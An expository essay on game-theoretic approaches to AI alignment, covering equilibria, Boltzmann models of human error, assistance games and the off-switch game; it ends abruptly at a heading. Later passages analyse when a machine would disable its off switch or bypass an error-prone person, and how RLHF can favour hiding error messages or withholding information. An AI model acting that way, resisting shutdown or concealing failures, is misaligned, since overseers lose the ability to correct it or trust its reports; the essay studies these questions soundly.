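# Game-theoretic models for aligning AI with human preferences, and the gap between ideal and human-like agents

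## What a game model assumes about its players

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI alignment as the attempt to make AI systems act consistently with human intentions, social norms and ethical constraints. This is difficult partly because nobody can write all of these down in advance, so a system has to infer many of them from what people do, say and approve of.

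Aligning an AI with human preferences can be modeled as a game because the AI's best action depends on what people want, what they know and how they will respond. Game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices, provides exact definitions of success and sometimes proofs that a design achieves it. These proofs usually rely on the assumption that players choose perfectly, or perfectly except for random mistakes, but people in laboratory games don't choose in either way.

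### Games and equilibria

A game is a model of interaction that specifies the players, their possible actions, what each knows, and the payoff each receives for every outcome. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. Suppose a person and a household robot divide an evening's work. Each can cook or clean, the person is the better cook, and the evening goes badly if both do the same job. Each cell shows the payoff that both receive.

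| | Robot cooks | Robot cleans |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooks** | 0 | 3 |
| **Person cleans** | 2 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most, given the other players' policies. If the person cooks, the robot's best response is to clean. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. This game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the person cooks and the robot cleans, and each earns 3. In the other, they swap jobs and each earns 2. The second is worse for both, but neither player can do better by changing jobs alone. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good for the players, and the definition does not determine which of several equilibria they will reach.

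The order of moves can determine which outcome the players reach. In a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy first and the other best-responds to it, so the leader chooses a policy by anticipating that response. For example, a person who starts cooking before the robot has picked a job gets the payoff of 3.

The discussion so far assumes a shared-payoff game, where the players differ at most in what they know and can do. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the person's payoffs in the table stay the same and the robot's become their negatives, the robot wants to duplicate whatever the person does, and no pair of fixed actions is stable. In the only equilibrium, the person cooks with probability 0.4 and the robot with probability 0.6, which gives the person an average payoff of 1.2. Visibly starting first helped the person in the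 shared-payoff game, but here it earns them 0 because the robot does the same task.

Alignment proposals use all of these forms. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows. In a preference game, two language-model policies compete for human approval. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Cai and colleagues also list attacker–defender games, in which one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave, and leader–follower games between a language model and the model that scores its answers. They also include games among many people who may misreport their preferences to sway the result.

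### The ideal agent and the noisy one

An ideal agent has a consistent utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Such an agent prefers an even chance of utility 10 or 0 to a certain utility of 4, because the gamble has an expected value of 5.

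In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms (for instance, they are not circular), then some utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, represents them. Economists concluded that they could infer people's preferences from their choices, and they call the result revealed preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the same idea through much of machine learning, where programs search for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. But the 1944 theorem does not show that anyone's preferences obey the axioms.

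Nobody chooses perfectly, and a model that gave every mistake a probability of zero would collapse at the first one. The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(b)), where the sum runs over all options b.

Here Q(a) is the expected value of option a, and the constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss; as β grows without limit the person becomes an ideal agent. With only two options, say tea and coffee, the rule reduces to

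P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[Q(tea) − Q(coffee)])).

If tea is worth 1 more than coffee and β is 1, the person takes tea 73 percent of the time. If tea is worth 3 more, this rises to 95 percent, so bigger mistakes are rarer. If the difference stays at 1 but β is 5, the person takes tea 99 percent of the time.

The same formula can be used in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. An observer who sees tea chosen 73 times in 100 can infer that β times the difference in value is about 1, but not how much of that is strength of preference and how much is care in choosing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human judgements scores highly. It commonly depends on this kind of inference, with people comparing pairs of answers and the two-option formula turning their comparisons into scores.

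Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the rule has mathematical advantages besides convenience. For example, it is the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) that fits certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. Researchers have also extended it to stated rewards and spoken instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that human error is systematic as well as random. People respond to the framing of a choice, rely too heavily on the first number they hear, weigh losses more than gains, and misjudge very small and very large probabilities.

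More data averages out random errors but not a systematic bias, which is a departure from ideal choice that leans one way. Suppose a person likes tea and coffee equally but tends to take whichever is first on the menu. At a café that always lists tea first, the person takes tea 73 percent of the time. After ten choices, a Boltzmann observer weakly believes that the person prefers tea, and after ten thousand it holds this false belief firmly. If the person had erred at random, as often towards coffee as towards tea, the observer's estimate would have settled at no preference.

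### Two ways to relax the equilibrium

The Boltzmann rule describes one person choosing alone. In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player follows the Boltzmann rule and computes the value of its actions from the others' actual, error-prone policies. With β = 1, the cooking game has only one such equilibrium. The person cooks about 94 percent of the time and the robot cleans about as often, for an average payoff of roughly 2.6 instead of 3. The poorer equilibrium, with the jobs reversed, disappears at this level of noise.

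Players in a quantal response equilibrium still have correct beliefs about one another and make mistakes only when acting on them. Level-k reasoning instead allows players' beliefs to be wrong. A level-0 player does something simple, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Each player above level 0 acts optimally on the belief that everyone else thinks exactly one step less, which may be quite wrong.

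### Guessing two thirds of the average

These models make clearly different predictions in a simple guessing game. Everybody in a group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so nobody gains by guessing higher. If everybody sees this, the average is at most 66.7, so nobody gains by guessing above 44.4. Repeating this argument indefinitely leaves only 0, the unique Nash equilibrium. By contrast, a level-0 player guesses 50 on average, a level-1 player guesses two thirds of that, about 33, and a level-2 player guesses about 22.

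Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this version with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. The average first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses fell near 33 or near 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. Given the other players' guesses, the best guess was about 25, so a player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost.

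Guesses moved closer to the equilibrium as players gained experience. Over four rounds with the same group, the median guess in each session dropped from around 30 to between 3 and 10. This gives the equilibrium assumption some support, but Nagel found no sign that most people were reasoning more deeply as they went. The most common guess stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, and guesses fell because that average fell.

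Readers of a Danish newspaper played the game over the internet in a trial with nearly three hundred times as many players as Nagel's sessions. Øvlisen (2009) reports the results in *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, in a chapter written with the economist Jean-Robert Tyran. The average guess among the 19,196 players was 32.41, hardly any closer to equilibrium than in Nagel's sessions. Guesses spiked again at 33 and 22, and about 2 percent of players chose 0. Random error would have spread the guesses out, so it doesn't explain the spikes.

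These results could mean that people reason badly, or that they reason well about others who reason badly. Øvlisen tested this by inviting the players back and giving 1,520 of them a single opponent, a computer that drew a number at random. With two players, the target is always closer to the lower number, so 0 never loses, and players don't need any beliefs about other people to see this. Fewer than 12 percent chose 0, and the average guess was 27.76. Øvlisen concedes that a plainer description of the rules would have raised that share considerably, and guessing 1 instead of 0 barely reduces the chance of winning. But other low guesses were also rare. So although level-k reasoning predicts the spikes, it probably overstates how well people reason, because it attributes all of their error to their beliefs about others, and most of these players erred when such beliefs were irrelevant.

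### When a costly choice is not a mistake

The ultimatum game shows that people can depart from the game theorist's prediction without making an error, random or systematic. A proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and a responder accepts it or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. Across 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found that responders turned down 16 percent of offers, even though the average offer was 40 percent of the total.

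These responders may lose their temper and act against their own interest, or they may prefer getting nothing to letting an unfair proposer keep the larger share, in which case refusing gets them what they want. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the ultimatum game with an "impunity" game, in which proposers keep their share whatever the responder does. Proposers chose between an even split and 80:20 in their own favour without knowing which game they were playing, so unfair offers were about equally common in both. Responders knew which game it was, and they refused the unfair split 33.3 percent of the time in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent of the time in the impunity game. They also reported more anger in the impunity game, even though they refused less often.

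One consistent preference can yield both patterns. Suppose a responder's utility is her own share minus α times the amount by which the proposer's share exceeds hers, with α ≥ 0. If she accepts 20 and the proposer keeps 80, her utility is 20 − 60α. In the ultimatum game, refusing leaves both players with nothing, so her utility is 0 and she should refuse whenever α exceeds one third. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps the 80 even if she refuses, so refusing gives her −80α, which is worse than accepting at any α. She is an ideal agent in both games, with a utility function that depends on the proposer's share as well as her own.

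Some earlier experiments, however, found similar refusal rates in the two games. A preference for equal outcomes also does not fully explain why people refuse offers. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that people refuse the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Responders apparently judge the proposer's conduct as well as the division. An assistant that assumed its user wanted only money would treat such refusals as errors and might prevent them.

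### Where the assumption enters

An alignment game can misrepresent its players in two places. One is the human model, which is the AI system's assumption about how a person's actions depend on their preferences. The system uses this model to infer payoffs from choices, as RLHF does with comparisons of answers. If the model doesn't match how people behave, a problem called misspecification, the game's payoffs are wrong from the start. The tea drinker and the refused offer are both examples.

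A designer who takes an equilibrium as the game's solution also assumes that the players will play it. This may be reasonable when the players are computer programs, because the designer can train each one towards a best response to the other. The payoffs in a preference game still come from human judgements, though, so a faulty human model still distorts them. When one of the players is a person, the machine's equilibrium policy is a best response to the person's equilibrium policy, but it may not be a best response to anything a real person does, even if the machine has the payoffs exactly right. In Nagel's sessions, the equilibrium guess of 0 lost even though everyone knew what the prize was and how to win it.

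## Assistance games: a person who knows the goal and a machine that does not

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff that only the person knows, so the machine has to learn what she wants while it helps her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this game as a formal definition of the alignment problem.

Assistance games address two problems with inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward function that explains a person's recorded behaviour. The first is that a machine that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. A designer can avoid this by giving the machine the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second problem, which is harder to avoid, is the assumption that the person acts efficiently,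 as if nobody were watching. People who want to teach a learner to make coffee explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and let the learner try, all of which is less efficient than just making a cup.

### The model

The game has seven parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the machine.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ.
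- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what the person wants, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀(s, θ), the prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ. Both players know it.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from the prior, and the person learns θ. In each round, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The machine's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so it cannot learn directly from the reward it receives. The person's policy can also depend on θ. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected sum of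 discounted rewards.

In a 2014 paper, Alan Fern and colleagues had already modelled a machine that helps someone whose goal it doesn't know. Their model treats the goal as a part of the state that the machine can't see, and the person as part of the machine's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the hidden goal but made the person a player, who can choose an action partly for what the machine will infer from it. This gives the person a reason to teach the machine, even though the reward has no term for teaching.

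### Paperclips and staples

The main example has two turns. The person first makes two paperclips (2,0), one paperclip and one staple (1,1), or two staples (0,2). The machine then makes 90 paperclips (90,0), 50 of each (50,50), or 90 staples (0,90). A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the machine's prior over θ is uniform from 0 to 1.

A person acting alone would make two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. Making one of each, (1,1), is worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for every θ. This ties with the other two options at θ = 0.5 and is worse than one of them at every other value, so (1,1) is never strictly best.

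The machine's choice depends on its belief about θ after it sees what she made. The reward is linear in θ, so only the mean of this belief matters. If the mean is m, the expected reward is 90m for paperclips, 50 for the mixture and 90(1 − m) for staples. The mixture is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Now suppose the person makes (2,0) when θ is high, (0,2) when it is low, and (1,1) in some range centred on 0.5. After (1,1) the machine's mean is 0.5, and it makes 50 of each. After the other two actions it makes 90 of whatever she made. Her choice then determines the total for both turns:

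| Person makes | Machine makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | (90,0) | 92θ |
| (1,1) | (50,50) | 51 |
| (0,2) | (0,90) | 92(1 − θ) |

She should make one of each when 51 is at least both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which means θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). With these limits, the machine's mean estimate of θ after (2,0) is about 0.78, so making 90 paperclips is its best response, and the two policies form an equilibrium.

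At θ = 0.52, for example, she would get 1.04 on her own turn from making two paperclips and 1 from making one of each. If she makes two paperclips, the machine makes 90 more, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, the machine makes the mixture, worth 50, for a total of 51, so giving up 0.04 on her own turn gains her 3.2 on the machine's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the policy of acting as if alone "demonstration by expert". The machine's best response to it is inverse reinforcement learning, but a person who understands that the machine learns this way can do better by departing from the behaviour it assumes. In this game the average benefit is small, because teaching matters only when θ is near 0.5. Averaged over all θ, the pair earns 69 if she acts as if alone and about 69.27 if she teaches. Teaching still recovers nearly all of the loss from the machine's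 ignorance, because the average would be only 69.28 if the machine knew θ from the start.

The effect was larger in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place on a grid and stayed there, so the machine learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator also visited the other rewarding area, and the machine did better on every measure. It also did better when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in her behaviour. It learned nothing from her path if it assumed she acted randomly, and it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path if it assumed she acted perfectly.

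### What the machine has to remember

Cooperative games are extremely hard to solve when the players have different private information. Each player may have to consider everything the others might have seen, and the known general algorithms take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the two-player game to a single-agent problem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but doesn't know θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule, such as "make two paperclips if θ is above 0.6, and otherwise one of each". The person applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from what she does. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. The coordinator's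 problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one agent acts without seeing the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ).

The coordinator updates its belief b, a probability distribution over Θ, by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(aᴴ | s, θ).

The last term is the probability that the person's policy assigns to her action if θ is what she wants. Future states and rewards depend only on the current state, θ and later actions, so two histories that lead to the same state and the same belief allow the same expected future reward. In some optimal pair of policies, the machine's action therefore depends only on the state and its belief, and the person's action depends only on those and θ. She can calculate the machine's belief because she knows the prior and has seen the same events.

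The reduction still leaves a great deal of computation, since the coordinator must choose among all possible rules for the person. With four actions and six possible goals, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 rules to consider for each action of the machine. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this search. A Bellman update computes the value of a plan from the values of the plans that could follow it, working backwards from the end of the game. At each step, the program already has the machine's future response to every action the person could take. Since she knows θ, the program can calculate what each action is worth to her under each θ, and so predict what she will do:

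V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · Σ π(aᴴ | Q) · Q(s, θ, aᴴ), where the sum runs over her actions.

Here Q(s, θ, aᴴ) is the expected value of what follows if she takes action aᴴ and the machine carries out its plan, and π gives the probability of each action as a function of those values. The update works with the Boltzmann rule or any other such rule, so the person no longer has to be rational. But the designer must know the rule, and her choices must depend on values that correctly anticipate the machine's response.

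Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game. With three possible recipes, the old method took 394 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

### Teaching and interpretation

In one version of the cooking game, the person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and can't say which. The machine begins by preparing meat. In the optimal solution, the person then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be wasteful if she were alone, but preparing bread would leave the machine unsure, because both recipes need it. The machine infers from her waiting that she wants a sandwich, since she would have started on the tomatoes for soup. With this solution, the pair always made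 the right dish. When the person instead chose at random among useful ingredients and the machine interpreted her choices accordingly, they failed up to half the time.

Researchers call the person's behaviour pedagogic and the machine's reading of it pragmatic. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define these terms through successive levels, as in level-k reasoning. A literal person pursues her goal, perhaps with random errors, without considering what the machine learns. A literal machine assumes that she is literal. A pedagogic person chooses actions that are informative to a literal machine, and a pragmatic machine assumes that she is pedagogic.

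*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building game to show how much the last step can matter. One block stands on another, and the person and then the machine will each add one more. The goal is either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the machine initially gives A a probability of 0.2, and the person, who wants A, puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and a literal person who wanted B would do it half the time. The literal machine's belief in A therefore rises only to one third, so it puts its block on top and completes B. Putting her own block on top would have made A impossible, so neither move gets her the shape she wants, no matter how rational the machine assumes she is.

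After a block at the side, a pragmatic machine completes A, because a pedagogic person who wanted B would have put her block on top. That move rules out A, so even a literal machine would identify B. The inference depends on how reliable the person expects a literal machine to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that she expects it to make occasional mistakes, and fewer of them after a block on top. If it never erred, it would build B after either move, and someone who wanted B would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The more reliable she expects it to be, the smaller the difference between the two moves, and the more sensitive to that difference she has to be.

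Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning, from the literal machine to the pedagogic person to the pragmatic machine, gives an exact optimal solution to games that meet three conditions. Every goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares. Signalling must not reduce the payoff, so that the pair does as well as if the machine had already known the goal. Both players must be fully rational, in the limit where β grows without bound. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, because it has only three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and teaching at θ = 0.52 reduces the payoff by 0.04. Where the conditions hold, computing time grows only in proportion to the product of the number of goals, the number of actions the person has and the number the machine has. They tested the method in simulations of the block game, without human participants.

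What happens if the person isn't teaching? In the block game, with the same prior of 0.2 for A, the share of games that end in the right shape is easy to work out:

| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal person** | 80% | 60% |
| **Pedagogic person** | 80% | 100% |

The literal machine always builds B, which is right 80 percent of the time. The pragmatic machine makes a mistake when a literal person wants B but happens to start at the side, because it treats that arbitrary choice as a signal.

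Milli and Dragan proved that in every shared-payoff game, a literal machine with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pragmatic machine with a literal person. In their proof, replacing the pedagogic person with a literal one can't help the literal machine, because the pedagogic person is by definition at least as good a partner for it. Then replacing the literal machine with a pragmatic one can't help either, because the literal machine is the best response to a literal person. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the machine will meet therefore risks less from a wrong guess by choosing the literal machine.

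Milli and Dragan also tested both machines on data from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, and the machine had to infer which of the eight combinations was true. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The pragmatic machine used a model of teaching that researchers had tuned to this experiment. Yet it did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people differ in how much they teach, and this variation harms the pragmatic machine's performance more.

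Malik and colleagues' results point the other way, but nearly all the people in their experiments were simulated. The simulated person and the machine made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time when the person taught, even with Boltzmann errors, compared with about 70 percent when she was rational but didn't teach and 40 percent when she was neither rational nor teaching. Their pilot study with real people showed some signs of teaching, but they call it "very preliminary". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic machine responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That is true for the person who wants shape A, but the person who wants B gains this control only once she knows how the machine interprets a block at the side.

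### Learning to cooperate by playing

The solutions so far require someone to compute both policies in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the players can reach good policies through repeated play. In each of T rounds, the person sees a θ and acts, the machine sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward. The θ may change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins. Unlike the machine in the 2016 game, this one also sees the reward after each round, though not what a different response would have earned.

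The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. There are exponentially many pairs, too many for a program to check. The machine's policy works like a menu from which the person chooses whatever suits her θ. In the paperclip game, the menu offers 90 paperclips to someone who makes two paperclips, 50 of each to someone who makes one of each, and 90 staples to someone who makes two staples. A new item adds less value to a long menu than to a short one, a property called submodularity. For problems with this property, fast algorithms can come within a known factor of the best value.

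Here the factor is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. The players' total reward is at least that share of the best pair's, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of her actions stand for whole machine policies, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor with a comparable shortfall unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

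The 63 percent figure is a worst-case guarantee, and many games will allow a higher percentage. But it covers only games in which each round is a single exchange, and it requires the person to follow an algorithm too. She must calculate what a central planner would choose for both players, play her half, and change strategy seldom enough for the machine to adapt. The machine needs only a list of its own possible actions and the rewards it receives.

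In a related game, the machine commits to a policy and then the person, who may be Boltzmann-rational, responds. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) found that the machine can learn her reward efficiently if its policies change her surroundings enough. For instance, it can unlock different doors in a maze to see which way she goes.

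### When each player sees only part of the world

In the 2016 game, both players see the full state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the more realistic case in which each player receives only partial observations. This adds a set of possible observations for each player and their probabilities given the state and the actions. The machine may now have private information, so the reduction to a belief about θ no longer works, and finding an optimal pair of policies is again as hard as the general problem.

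One question about assistance games is whether a machine that fully shares the person's goal would ever keep information from her. An action is observation-interfering if some other action has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it.

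Suppose the person asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Only the machine can see which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. The optimal machine removes the incompatible ones, and she installs one of those that remain. Each removal counts as interference, because she sees less than the full list. But if she knows the machine's policy, the shortened list is worth more to her than the full one, since it shows her what is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games an optimal machine must take interfering actions, but that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the machine's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. The machine also doesn't need to take interfering actions if it has no private information or can simply tell her what it knows. They doubt that it can always tell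 her, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what she wants. Suppose she cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, but only a little about the processor's brand. If she has to choose between two computers with ordinary processors, her choice will reveal only the minor preference. If the assistant makes one of them look like it is built for graphics chips, her choice will reveal the important preference, which the assistant can use when it later chooses for her. She could avoid this by agreeing with the assistant on a code in which picking the first computer means "I prefer graphics chips", but few people would choose a computer that way. If both sides can tell each other what they know, this incentive to interfere disappears as well.

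The remaining reason to interfere depends on how the human is modeled. A person has to choose between two settings of a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short help page identifies the better setting, and a long one also gives its value. An ideal agent would choose correctly with either page. With the short page, the better setting has an expected value of 4, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses it 98 percent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the long page, she almost always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average falls to 3.86, so the optimal machine shows her the short page.

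The result in this example comes entirely from the Boltzmann rule, which assumes that people choose more carelessly when they know little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by the difficulty of reading a long page, but their calculation doesn't include the page's length. If real people made their mistakes for other reasons, the machine would be withholding information without any benefit.

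This interference doesn't have to give the person false beliefs. If she knows the machine's policy, she can still assign correct probabilities to what she hasn't seen, though she will be less certain than she would be without the interference. This is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

### How the incentives differ from RLHF

Emmons and colleagues describe RLHF as one algorithm for playing an assistance game of this kind, in which the person can only pick the better of two attempts at a task. RLHF can reward behaviour very different from what an optimal pair of policies would produce.

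In one example, a machine installs software on a remote computer and succeeds half the time. The computer keeps no log unless the machine switches logging on first. The person then either runs an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or does nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, for an expected value of 0.5. The optimal machine therefore switches logging on, even though this exposes its failure half the time.

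Under RLHF, the same machine may do better by leaving the log off. Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that when evaluators see only part of what happened, training can favour policies that hide error messages, because an attempt looks better when no error is visible. In the assistance game, the payoff depends on whether the experiment works, and her approval matters only as evidence about θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that approval of individual outputs tends not to reflect the later effects of a decision. The payoff in an assistance game includes these effects because it is summed over the whole interaction.

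The comparison is between RLHF, which companies use to train large language models, and an ideal solution to an assistance game. Exact methods have solved only small assistance games, although AssistanceZero, a system from 2025, approximates solutions to larger ones. A machine that plays an assistance game with a faulty model of the human can also misjudge what people want.

### What the model idealises

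The person knows θ exactly. In the paperclip game, she has to know that her θ is 0.52 and not 0.56, because at 0.56 she should make two paperclips. The model does not cover a person who is still working out what she wants or who changes her mind partway through.

Both players know the prior over θ, which the person needs to predict what the machine will infer from her actions. The prior must also give the true θ a probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability, so a machine that starts with zero for the true θ will never discover it.

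The players coordinate their policies before the game starts. The paperclip game has another equilibrium, in which the person makes two staples to ask for paperclips and two paperclips to ask for staples. At θ = 0.9, its total is 81.2, only slightly below the natural equilibrium's 82.8. But if the person follows the natural code and the machine follows the reversed one, they get 10.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal pair of policies is only the best the players could do with perfect coordination, and leave open how a person and a machine would achieve that coordination.

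Assistance games assume that the machine's model of the human is correct. The 2018 method allows for people who make mistakes, but the designer still has to specify how people's choices depend on what they want. The case for a machine that lets people switch it off relies on a similar assumption. Milli and Dragan warn that designers who turn to learning because they can't specify an objective may find it at least as hard to specify a model of the person.

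## The off switch: how deference depends on human error

A machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied an assistance game, in which a machine serves a person without fully knowing her goal. They proved that the machine would leave its off switch alone if she never made mistakes. If she does make mistakes, its choice depends on how often she makes them and how sure it is of what she wants.

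In the game, the machine is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch and going ahead. Both players receive U.
- It can switch itself off. Both receive 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or presses the off switch, for a payoff of 0.

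### Why deferring to a rational person is never worse

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of deferring, and the right side is that of the better alternative. Deferring is never worse, because the person's decision is free information about U, which can't hurt a rational decision-maker. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a machine that is 99 percent sure gains by asking, because the person's answer will prevent a mistake in the other 1 percent of cases.

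The proof requires her decision to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random with probability q, deferring would yield (1 − q)·E[U], which never exceeds the better of the two alternatives. The machine would then have the same reason to guard against her pressing the switch as against any other random shutdown.

### A surer machine demands a more reliable person

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person decides wrongly with probability e. The machine's options have these expected values:

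- Deferring: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e
- Acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Switching off: 0

If p is above one half, the machine does better to act than to switch off, and it does better to defer than to act only if e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is how often the machine would be wrong on its own, it defers exactly when it expects her to be wrong less often than it would be.

| Machine's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of deferring if e = 10% | Highest error rate it tolerates |
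|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

The same person, wrong one time in ten, keeps control of the first two machines but loses control of the third. In the limit, a machine that is certain of U defers only to someone who never makes mistakes, and even then it gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

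Their own model of error is the Boltzmann rule, under which she allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). If β is 0.22, she errs 10 percent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 45 percent of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. A machine with p = 0.6 would therefore consult her when the stakes are larger and bypass her when they are smaller.

For a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that deferring beats the next best option by

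Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly her permission responds to the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss her overruling would cause if it were unrelated to U. The first term is the benefit that comes from her overruling being related to U, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The machine defers if Δ is positive.

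By this formula, the incentive to defer can be small. With a perfectly rational person and an action worth 5 on average, deferring gains 0.42 if the standard deviation σ is 5, but only 0.004 if σ is 2. A designer could try to strengthen the incentive by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the machine less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

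### Other beliefs and other errors

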